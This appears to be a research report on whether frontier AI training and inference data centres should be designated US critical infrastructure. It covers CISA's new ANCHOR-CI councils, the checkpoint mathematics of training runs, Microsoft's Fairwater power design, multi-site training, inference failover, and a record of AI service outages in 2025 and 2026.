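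ARI attributes the refusal to space already having regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications and the Pentagon for defence uses, and says AI has no equivalent. That may well have influenced the decision, but the officials' stated objection, that space was already embedded in other sectors, applies to AI too.

Montgomery has a better answer to that objection. In his testimony, he accepts that space is entangled with other sectors and says this "is precisely why it is necessary" to designate it, because responsibility is currently scattered among several agencies. A president who accepted this reasoning would have grounds to designate both space and AI. The reasoning would also help ARI, because the case for designating AI would depend less on ARI's only partly convincing claim that AI's risks are unique.

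Even if ARI is right about AI in general, its argument supports designating model developers more than designating clusters, because the most unusual hazards affect models. Many of the dangers it describes for data centres, such as damaged transformers, severed cables and an unreliable grid, also threaten ordinary data centres. Two exceptions are the theft of weights from the building and side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets such as encryption keys from a site's sounds or fluctuating power use. ARI counts side-channel attacks among AI's unique threats, and a training site holding valuable weights would be a natural target. The distinctive dangers are therefore a better argument for covering Site T than Site I, whose main danger is an ordinary outage with unusually serious consequences.

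### The councils that replaced the old framework

In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a forum in which companies and officials discuss infrastructure risks. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the administration ended in March 2025. Under ANCHOR-CI, companies may no longer need a new critical infrastructure sector to get a council of their own.

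Smart Cities Dive describes four types of council:

- Sector councils serve the existing critical infrastructure sectors.
- Cross-sector councils deal with problems that link several sectors.
- Industry councils serve industries that span more than one sector.
- Regional councils deal with the risks in a particular area.

Data-centre and cloud companies are obvious candidates for an industry council. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official, says that both have lacked "a natural home" in the sector system. This seems to conflict with Algeier's statement that data centres are already integrated, but both could be true if companies take part through a group designed for another industry. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by another former CISA official, gives AI threats as a possible subject for a cross-sector council. CISA could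 create either kind of council without asking the president for a new sector, so Mayer could get his data-centre council fairly quickly.

CISA has much more control over these councils than it had over the old ones. Industries used to organise their own councils and choose the representatives, but now CISA's director approves the members and can appoint more. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from FDD, the think tank where Montgomery works, says this could help CISA bring people together faster in an emergency. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, is warier. He told CyberScoop that membership shouldn't depend on a company being in favour with a particular agency or administration (*DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*). The founding notice doesn't explain how the director will choose members.

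The councils' legal protections are also incomplete. The secretary of homeland security exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise require it to announce its meetings and make its records public. Members can therefore meet in private, but the former official writing in CyberScoop warns that people can still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

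Industry groups are more worried about liability. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says that the old system let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that the new charter omits that protection. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of water utilities. But FDD says that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old legal protections. FDD most likely means the exemption from the advisory-committee law, since that's the only protection it describes in detail.

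The missing protection could matter a lot for AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they compete fiercely, so their lawyers may be nervous about meetings to compare outages, suppliers and security spending. A lab that nearly lost its model weights might also hesitate to tell officials if doing so could lead to an investigation. Making AI a critical infrastructure sector wouldn't obviously solve this, because the new sector's council would presumably operate under the same rules.

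### Who would lead an AI sector?

ARI's paper recommends an "AI-specific" lead agency. Its co-author Jessica Maksimov told Johnson that CISA makes the most sense, because it already leads several sectors and can coordinate across the whole government. The American Security Project also chose CISA.

Hayden expects agencies to fight over jurisdiction, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration. He recalled similar arguments about space, where the difficulty was "trying to find an owner" whom everyone in government would accept. Even so, he told Johnson that he expects at least frontier models to be covered one day, perhaps through the existing IT and telecommunications sectors.

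Agencies already share the work on AI security. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that a presidential order in June made CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. But CISA is not on the White House's AI task force, Geller (2026) reported on 2 November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. If the president made CISA the lead agency for AI, the White House would be relying on an agency it had left off its own task force.

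Kolasky has a more basic worry about adding a sector and telling it to work like the others. He told Johnson that the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Yet he too expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data-centre operators, will eventually be designated. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, goes further and calls current critical-infrastructure policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task", because its boundaries are unclear and agencies and industries apply it unevenly. That is a strong argument against using sector status to regulate AI, but a weaker one against a modest designation that only provides a forum and some technical help.

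The help depends on the capacity of CISA, which has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and scaled back its assistance to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people have left, including key experts in AI security. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it didn't get initial access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies did.

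CISA is already the lead agency for nine of the 16 sectors. In his written testimony, Montgomery says the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut the agency's funding by $707 million, to just over $2 billion. He also describes a 65 percent cut ($58 million) to its work with companies and other outside partners, the work a new sector would need most. Supporters of designation recognise the problem. The American Security Project also requests more money and staff for CISA, and ARI wants Congress to build up the government's ability to coordinate and share warnings.

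CISA showed some signs of rebuilding in September, when it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). But Andersen, the acting director, said at a conference on 9 September that "we've made a lot of really bad decisions over the last decades" (The Record, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, 2026). He also said that CISA must concentrate its limited resources on the most consequential risks (MeriTalk).

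A week later Andersen told reporters that he wanted to hire general infrastructure experts, not advisers dedicated to one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he said (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This is a sensible way to run a small agency, but it doesn't fit well with ARI's request for an AI-specific lead, because securing a training cluster against a foreign intelligence service is specialised work.

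CISA's plans could still change. In October it published a strategy that sets a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its leadership is changing too. On 2 November, Andersen was nearing the legal time limit on serving as acting director, and no nominee was in sight (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). The president has since nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November.

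If the president created an AI sector during this review, the owners of Site T and Site I would probably get a council and a named contact well before they got much hands-on help. That would be a bigger change for Site T's owner, who may have no established place in the current system, than for Site I's, who can already work with CISA through the IT sector.

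## How does losing a training site differ from losing an inference site?

Training and inference sites fail differently, though most proposals to designate AI compute as critical infrastructure treat them alike. If a training site loses power for an afternoon, the run finishes about an afternoon late, whereas the same outage at an inference site leaves its users without answers unless another site takes over. The difference shrinks as the outage gets longer, and after several months losing the training site may be worse, because few other places could host a large training run.

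### How a training run fails and recovers

Training normally runs in lockstep. The chips combine their results at the end of each step and update the weights together, so when one fails, the rest have to wait. The usual recovery, which *MoFa* (2025) outlines in a study of training performance, goes roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software notices that a chip has stopped responding, often after a time limit of about a minute.
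2. The software finds the faulty server and removes it from the job.
3. A spare server takes its place, and the machines re-establish their connections.
4. Every chip loads the last checkpoint.
5. The run repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint and then carries on.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint needs to contain the optimiser's running averages (which determine how far each weight moves at the next step), the state of the random-number generators and a count of the steps completed, as well as the weights. A run restarted with all of these can continue almost as if it had not been interrupted.

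Saving a checkpoint takes time too, so the operator has to choose how often to do it. Let S be the time that each save holds up training, M the average time between failures, and T the time between saves. The fraction of time lost is then about

S/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work, since an average failure comes halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule:

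T = √(2 × S × M)

The rule dates from 1974, and engineers have used it ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds). This figure is old by the standards of the field. If each save holds up training for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 11,160), or about 472 seconds, so the run should save roughly every 8 minutes. It would lose 2.1 percent of its time to saving and another 2.1 percent to repeated work, about 4 percent in all.

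Ten seconds is a reasonable assumption because modern systems do most of the copying in the background while training continues. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got the whole process below 10 seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that saves took 18 to 32 seconds on a 504-GPU run.

The exact interval between saves doesn't matter much. In its best phase, the 504-GPU run saved every 81.5 minutes and lost 1.82 percent of its time, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72 percent. Operators of bigger runs make the same trade-off. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the team behind Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, used an equivalent formula and saved every 48 minutes.

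The rule leaves out the time needed to find a fault and restart. Five minutes per failure would add 2.7 percentage points to the time lost in the Llama 3 example, for a total of about 7 percent. That fits Meta's report that more than 90 percent of elapsed time went on useful training. Slow saves can waste as much time as the frequent failures of a large cluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimates that Meta's research jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs also spent about 90 percent of their time on useful training, assuming that each save and each restart took five minutes.

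### Larger clusters fail more often

A training job on more chips fails more often, since the failure of any one chip can stop it. The best recent data come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and a test on 98,000.

| Training job | GPUs | Average time between failures | Share of time spent on useful training |
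|---|---|---|---|
| Run in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 56 hours | About 98% in the best phase, not counting restarts |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 16,000 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, conventional recovery | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, new recovery method | 98,000 | 18 minutes (assumed) | 80% |

The 2.6-hour figure is calculated from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, assuming eight GPUs per server. At that rate a 98,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute figure means that failures rose faster than the number of chips. Estimates of failure rates also vary a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the rate at one failure every 4 to 8 hours for 512 GPUs, about ten times the rate in the 504-GPU run.

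At 100,000 GPUs, the main problem with conventional recovery is the restart. It takes up to ten minutes, which leaves as few as eight of every 18 minutes for training, not counting time spent repeating work.

Meta divided the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the other 11 keep training. The repaired group then copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins. This cuts the complete stall to about three minutes per failure. Meta checked the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs. It ran the full-size test only once and briefly, so the 80 percent figure is calculated from very few failures.

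At Fairwater's rack density, Site T's 600 MW would power about 310,000 chips. If they all worked on one job and failed at Meta's rate, a failure would occur about every six minutes, less time than a conventional restart takes. The owner would have to isolate failures as Meta does or split the campus among several jobs.

A power cut that stops every group at once is worse than a broken chip because no healthy group remains to copy from, so the run has to restart from its last checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds a step, so a site-wide failure would erase at most about 33 minutes of work.

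Some failures take much longer to resolve. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that stopping, diagnosing and resuming can take from several hours to days. Chips that give wrong results without crashing are especially difficult. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and individual investigations took from several hours to several days.

The newest checkpoints may already contain the damage by the time someone notices it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping only the last three, so the oldest would be at most half an hour old. An operator worried about slow corruption, whether from a bad chip or a saboteur, would also have to keep much older copies.

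### What 99.9 percent availability means for each

A site that is available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for 8.8 hours a year. If those hours came in a single outage, a training run would lose about 0.1 percent of the year, plus the time to restart and to repeat up to half an hour of work.

Many short power cuts would be worse for training than one long one. If the 8.8 hours came as 88 six-minute cuts, each followed by a ten-minute restart and 17 minutes of repeated work, the run would lose about 48 hours. That's still only 0.6 percent of the year, while Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5 percent to ordinary failures. Site T's owner would gain far more from better recovery software than from a better power supply.

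Developers sometimes stop training by choice. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one such decision in August.

For inference, the same 8.8 hours leave users without service. A training run can make up the lost work later, but an answer that a hospital needed on Tuesday is no use on Wednesday. The harm depends on how well users can manage without the service.

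Training can tolerate losing a site for a while fairly well, but a single dead chip can stall a whole training job. Inference is sensitive to the loss of a site but tolerates the loss of a chip. An inference service handles most requests separately, so when a server dies, the service loses the requests that server was working on and the other servers take the new ones.

### Fairwater's power supply

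Ordinary data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. Lawrence (2026) describes two long-standing principles in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, an opinion piece for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. A site should be able to run independently of the grid, and it should have enough duplicate equipment for staff to maintain any part without a shutdown. In an outage, batteries typically supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start.

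Microsoft left out generators and backup batteries for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta, along with the usual second power feed. It expects the site to achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9 percent, but this is not a record of how the site has performed. The site has some energy storage, but only to smooth out swings in the GPUs' power use. The omission applies specifically to the GPUs, so the data storage that holds the checkpoints may have backup power.

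A rough calculation shows why this could make sense for training. Spread evenly over five years, the site's estimated cost of $24.1 billion comes to about $13 million a day, or $550,000 an hour. At 99.9 percent availability, idle equipment would cost about $4.8 million a year. Raising availability to 99.99 percent would save $4.3 million of that a year, or about $22 million over five years.

Lawrence says that full backup for campuses above 100 MW often costs tens of millions of dollars to install, and the owner must then test the engines and keep them fueled. Atlanta is six times that size. If outages are short, generators for its GPUs would probably cost more than they saved.

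Lawrence still expects most builders to keep backup power, since computing equipment is so expensive that any outage is costly. He cites Applied Digital, which lost more than $60 million of production in outages at its cryptocurrency data centres in early 2024. The disagreement is mostly about rare, long blackouts. Five days without power at Atlanta would cost about $66 million, so an owner who expected even one such event might want the generators. The $13 million figure is crude, though, because it assumes that the equipment loses value steadily and leaves out the cost of releasing a model late.

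Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, may have a different design. Epoch AI judged from a September 2025 image that the backup generators at the first building there looked complete. An overhead image can't show whether they supply the GPUs or only the cooling, storage and offices. A regulator would have to ask, because Microsoft can move work between the two sites.

### What the Uptime surveys show

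The Uptime Institute has surveyed data-centre operators about AI redundancy and outages, but the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. In its *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025*, 69 respondents described the protection for their training equipment and could choose more than one answer. Fifty-two percent chose full fault tolerance, 14 percent chose basic capacity with no redundancy, and 13 percent had no resilience requirements. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error on the 52 percent is about 12 points either way.

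Few respondents can have been running anything like Site T. Of the 81 who answered a question about equipment, 28 percent trained AI on clusters of standard servers with no AI chips. The most common location was the organisation's own central data centre. The results therefore probably reflect companies that run modest training jobs in buildings that already had good backup, and they are weak evidence about frontier labs.

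In Uptime Institute's *Global Annual Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), only 11 percent of 339 respondents had experienced an outage that affected their AI applications. The few who rated the financial impact don't consistently show whether inference or training outages are worse. Three of 23 called the impact serious or severe for inference, compared with one of 27 for training. If "significant" ratings are included, the order reverses, with seven of 27 for training and four of 23 for inference.

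Anyone could pick the comparison from these surveys that suited their argument, so the reasons for treating training and inference differently have to come from how they work.

### Losses of days, months or years

Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* says the outage damaged OpenAI's relationship with Crusoe, the developer. The campus was only partly built at the time. At the $31.2 billion cost in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an outage of the whole site would now waste about $17 million a day. A rule that only required backup generators might not have helped, because the weather affected the cooling equipment.

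Construction records give a rough idea of how long it would take to replace a campus destroyed by a fire or an attack. Builders began clearing land for Fairwater Atlanta in April 2023. The first two buildings were running 30 months later and all four after 38 months, according to Epoch AI. The first Wisconsin building took 33 months. For later buildings in Wisconsin, Epoch AI assumes an average of two years.

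A rebuild could be faster if the foundations and substation survived, or slower because the owner would have to order hundreds of thousands of chips. Building at a new location might take longer still. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 MW or more.

The model can survive the loss of the building. Han and colleagues keep small, frequent updates in the memory of the training machines and send full checkpoints to remote storage, so the run can survive the loss of the whole cluster. However, "remote" may only mean outside the cluster, and a copy in the next building would be lost if a fire destroyed both. Microsoft's dedicated fibre network carries checkpoint copies between the Fairwater sites, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the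 Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade-press article written partly with AI.

Storing checkpoints at several sites protects the owner if one site is destroyed, but it also gives thieves more places to steal them from. A rule that requires off-site checkpoints should therefore require the second site to be as secure as the first.

If the owner has a good copy, the run can continue wherever the owner finds enough connected chips. Suppose Site T burns down with 30 days of training left, and the owner rents a cluster with a quarter of the computing capacity. The remaining work would take about 120 days. If no such cluster is available, the run can't resume until one is.

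Inference is easier to replace in this respect, because a provider can divide millions of separate requests among many small sites. Losing Site I is worse for the public in the first hour. After six months, however, its customers may have moved elsewhere, while Site T's owner may still have nowhere to train its next model.

### Could one training run survive the loss of a site?

More recent work suggests that spreading AI training over several sites for resilience is more feasible than Lawrence claims. Lawrence calls it a "non-starter", at least with current model designs, because the chips have to exchange results so quickly.

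Companies already train models across more than one building. Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in four buildings, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI worked out how a company could train a single model on 10 GW of computing spread over 23 sites. The company would need a 4,800 km fibre network costing about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5 percent longer.

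But spreading a training run across sites doesn't by itself make it more resilient. In Epoch's design, every site has to exchange results after each batch of data, so losing one would hold up the other 22 until the software dropped the lost site. Epoch lists the extra network links as extra points of failure.

A training run can survive the loss of a site only if the other sites can continue without it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. In the background, it exchanges pieces of the model with a central program, which merges the pieces it has and doesn't wait for learners that are down. When a learner comes back, it copies the current state from another learner.

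In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a conventional system that could shrink to work around failures did useful work 58 percent of the time. With eight learners, the figure was 88 percent, and the resulting models scored about the same on standard tests.

The learners can also be far apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. In separate tests, training continued after the loss of entire learners.

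These results show that the idea works, though not yet at the frontier. The models Meta trained in its 98,000-GPU test had several trillion parameters, hundreds of times more than DeepMind's. Epoch also expects companies to keep choosing single large campuses when they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run. According to Data Center Frontier, pre-training at Fairwater typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation can move. Losing that site would still interrupt pre-training, the hardest part of training to relocate.

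### How inference moves, and why spare capacity limits it

When an inference site fails, traffic-management software can send new requests to another site. The second site needs a copy of the weights, compatible software, suitable chips and any customer data the service uses. A server that only generates text has no long history to recover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that servers generating text as part of training can restart in under a minute by loading the weights, and a chatbot's servers do much the same job. Users whose answers were interrupted would have to ask again.

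If two sites are each available 99.9 percent of the time, fail independently, and can each carry the whole load, both will be down at the same time for only about 30 seconds a year. In practice, failures aren't fully independent, because a bad software update or trouble on a shared grid can affect both sites at once.

The bigger limit is that the second site needs idle chips. If equal sites share the load and the rest must be able to carry it when any one fails, each can run at only 50 percent of capacity with two sites, 80 percent with five, and 90 percent with ten. Large providers can therefore keep enough capacity in reserve more easily than small ones.

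If Site I is a 100 MW site, it would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch's rate. An idle twin would cost the same again, or about $2 million a day over five years. Lawrence is right that multi-site resilience is expensive for inference, but a provider can solve most of the problem by paying for more chips. Training at frontier scale also needs methods that nobody has yet shown to work at that size. That difference counts against his prediction that hardware costs and the growing need for customised equipment will probably make resilience as hard for inference as for training.

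Rerouting can make an outage worse if the provider doesn't have enough spare chips. Lawrence warns that redirected traffic can congest networks and cause further failures. The provider might have to turn some users away or give them a smaller model, and it would need to have decided in advance which users get priority.

Training chips may be the cheapest reserve for an inference site. If a provider paused training on 100 MW of a campus for a day to serve Site I's customers, it would delay about $2 million worth of training. Keeping a duplicate site idle costs about that much every day, even when nothing fails. A provider can use training chips this way only if they suit the model, the model's weights are already at the site, and the provider has a right to use the site. Site T's owner doesn't sell computing, so Site I's cloud company couldn't count on its help.

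### Site M and flexible use

Site M's owner can lend chips in this way because it already moves work between training and inference. Sharing seems common. In Uptime Institute's training survey, 71 percent of the 41 respondents who did both kinds of work ran them on the same infrastructure, although the sample is again tiny. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 21 percent of 648 operators named generative AI training as a reason for their most power-hungry racks, and the same share named inference. Abilene ran both kinds of work when only two of its buildings were in use.

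Future training methods may let a site's mix of training and inference change by the hour. In another DeepMind experiment, which imitated a daily cycle of demand, a training run added learners when spare chips were available and dropped them afterwards. With up to four times its usual number of learners, the run finished in 62 percent of the normal time, using the same total computing. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80 percent of the normal time. The model had only 2 billion parameters, but a company could use this approach to train at night on chips that serve customers during the day.

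At a campus like this, a label such as "training site" could create a loophole. An owner could get the label, leave out backup power for the chips because training can tolerate an outage, and later move a service that a hospital relies on into the same hall. Labeling the campus an "inference site" would be wasteful, because the owner would have to pay for continuous power to every chip when perhaps a tenth of them were serving anyone who urgently needed an answer.

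### What ordinary continuity rules would buy

Suppose a government applied the usual expectations for data centres to all three sites: backup power, duplicate equipment and a tested recovery plan.

At Site T, backup power would mostly save the owner a few hours of training a year. The owner bears nearly all of that loss and can decide whether generators are worth buying, so requiring them would do little for the public. Lawrence notes that in some countries critical status helps data centres get priority for fuel in a large blackout, but this wouldn't help a campus designed like Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup generators. A duty to keep recent and older checkpoints at a secure second location, and to test that they load, would protect much more of the owner's work for much less money, though a sensible owner would do this anyway.

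Site I is a better candidate for regulation, because its customers and their patients suffer harm that the cloud company may not have to pay for. Backup power would help, since Donnellan and colleagues found that power problems are still the leading cause of serious data-centre outages. But generators don't fix a failed cooling system or a bad software update. A rule about keeping the service running would cover all these causes. For example, it could require the provider to switch off the site in a drill, restore the hospitals' service from somewhere else within five minutes, and show that it had reserved enough chips to keep it going.

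The same test would suit Site M, since the duty would apply to whichever building runs the hospitals' service. The owner could run that service on the campus without generators, as long as another site could take over in time. Otherwise, the owner would have to install backup power for the chips that run the service or move it somewhere else.

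## How much would stop working if AI services failed?

AI services have failed repeatedly since the start of 2025, once for about 15 hours, and accounts of the biggest failures document no injuries, blackouts or halted public services. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the failures were partial or lasted a few hours at most, and there is little public data on which essential services would stop without AI. The case for protecting Site I, the cloud company's inference site, depends on what its hospital and government customers couldn't do without it.

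### Use and dependence

Two hospitals could send the same number of requests to the same model each day, and rank equally in a survey of usage, but depend on it to different degrees. One might use it to draft letters, so in an outage the staff would write the letters themselves and fall behind. The other might use it to pick out urgent scans and, over the years, have let go most of the radiologists who could do the sorting by hand, so that service couldn't continue for long without AI.

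An official judging whether an AI service is critical would need to know which of its customers have a fallback, and how many hours they could rely on that fallback before someone came to harm. ARI cites a survey on how often government employees use AI, but the survey doesn't provide either piece of information.

Some government uses clearly resemble the letter-writing. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials use AI to find weak points in the electricity grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. This is planning work, so if the model were unavailable for a day, the analysts would presumably finish a day late and the grid would keep running.

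Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the increasing use of AI to manage public utilities. An audit can establish which functions have a manual fallback and when staff last practised it, which a usage survey can't.

### The Carnegie paper

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that US critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, and are adopting it faster than anyone can protect them against the risks. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published the paper after a year of research. Kolasky is the former CISA official who doubted that adding another sector would work well.

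The paper's examples include managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and the paper predicts that the stakes will be higher this time. A failed AI model at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

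These examples mix models that give wrong answers with models that stop running. The fraud alert is a wrong answer, which backup power would not prevent. The utility's control system could fail either way, but it may not depend on a frontier cluster, since a utility can run a small specialised model on its own computers. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for using AI carefully in infrastructure than for designating the largest data centres as critical infrastructure.

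Its argument about jobs bears more directly on outages. As AI displaces human labour, fewer people can step in when something goes wrong. Dependence can therefore grow while usage stays flat, as happened at the second hospital. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications from the same sectors that are coming to rely on it. A grid operator that needed a remote model to recover from a blackout might lose the model in the same blackout.

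Pendleton and colleagues draw their recommendations to governments and businesses from established practice for introducing digital technology into critical systems. They put most weight on timing, arguing that resilience measures should come now, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changing course becomes too expensive. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky proposes a more basic first step of mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, because the consequences of digital failures are "not well understood".

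People should also be able to take over because AI may handle a crisis badly. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI used for monitoring, maintenance and decision support in infrastructure performs badly in cascading failures and in crises that go beyond its training. They recommend limiting its autonomy, with four modes of human oversight matched to how complex and risky the task is and how severe a failure would be. A utility that followed this advice would also be better prepared for an AI outage, because its staff would still know how to run the system.

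### Government and military reliance

The American Security Project comes closer than ARI to describing real dependence. It is concerned with AI systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for a federal decision, and says agencies and the military are rapidly adopting both. If officials can't decide a case without the model's analysis, an outage stops the work. But "rapidly" doesn't measure how widely these systems are used. The harm would also depend on how urgent the decision is, since a procurement office can usually wait a day but an air-defence crew can't.

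There is even less evidence about how much the military depends on AI services. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* (2026) notes that OpenAI has agreed to deploy its models within US defence networks, but the agreement doesn't show that the military depends on them. Those models may also run on separate computers from the public service, in which case a ChatGPT outage wouldn't affect them. A government could test its dependence by having each agency switch off its AI tools for a day and record what stopped working.

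### The largest AI outages of 2025 and 2026

The following are among the largest or best-documented failures.

| Date | Service | Duration | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 15 h 24 min | A software update cut GPU servers off from the network |
| 24 June 2025 | OpenAI's API | 13 min | A faulty network routing rule |
| March 2026 | Claude | Several hours | "Unprecedented demand" |
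| 14 July 2026 | ChatGPT on the web | 40 min | A routing change overloaded part of the system |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | 3 h 37 min | An outage at a Memphis data centre |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude | About 2 h 50 min | "Infrastructure issues" |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | About 1 h 30 min | A routing error |
| 25 November 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 4 h 24 min | Not stated |

An API lets other companies' software use a model, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. The entries for the first half of 2025 come from OpenAI's account of the June 9 failure and its *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Tom's Guide covered the March failure, and OpenAI (2026) explained the July failure. The September figures come from Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The last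 row comes from *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, a small tracking site.

The longest failure began when a routine update restarted a network program on OpenAI's rented GPU servers. The program clashed with OpenAI's own networking software, and the servers lost their connections, though their chips were undamaged. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, so engineers had to reinstall the servers' software. At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed. Even if 35 percent of requests had failed throughout the outage, the loss would have equalled about 5.4 hours of complete failure, which is within the 8.8 hours a year that 99.9 percent availability allows.

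Only the Grok failure traces to a particular site, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not disclose what went wrong there, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The known causes of the other failures are mostly software or routing errors.

The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents, with machine-written entries that don't represent its official views. The entries for two Claude outages, *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), and for a worldwide ChatGPT failure in July, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), mention no injuries. This is weak evidence of safety, since the monitor would probably miss small, scattered harms. For example, if a benefits office couldn't finish its cases on 3 September,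 claimants may have waited another day without anyone connecting the delay to a chatbot.

### The October 2025 Amazon cloud outage

An ordinary cloud failure four months after OpenAI's longest outage lasted about as long but disrupted far more. On 19 and 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed in its Northern Virginia region. Goodin (2025), in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, reports that Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports about services from 3,500 organisations. The messaging app Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*.

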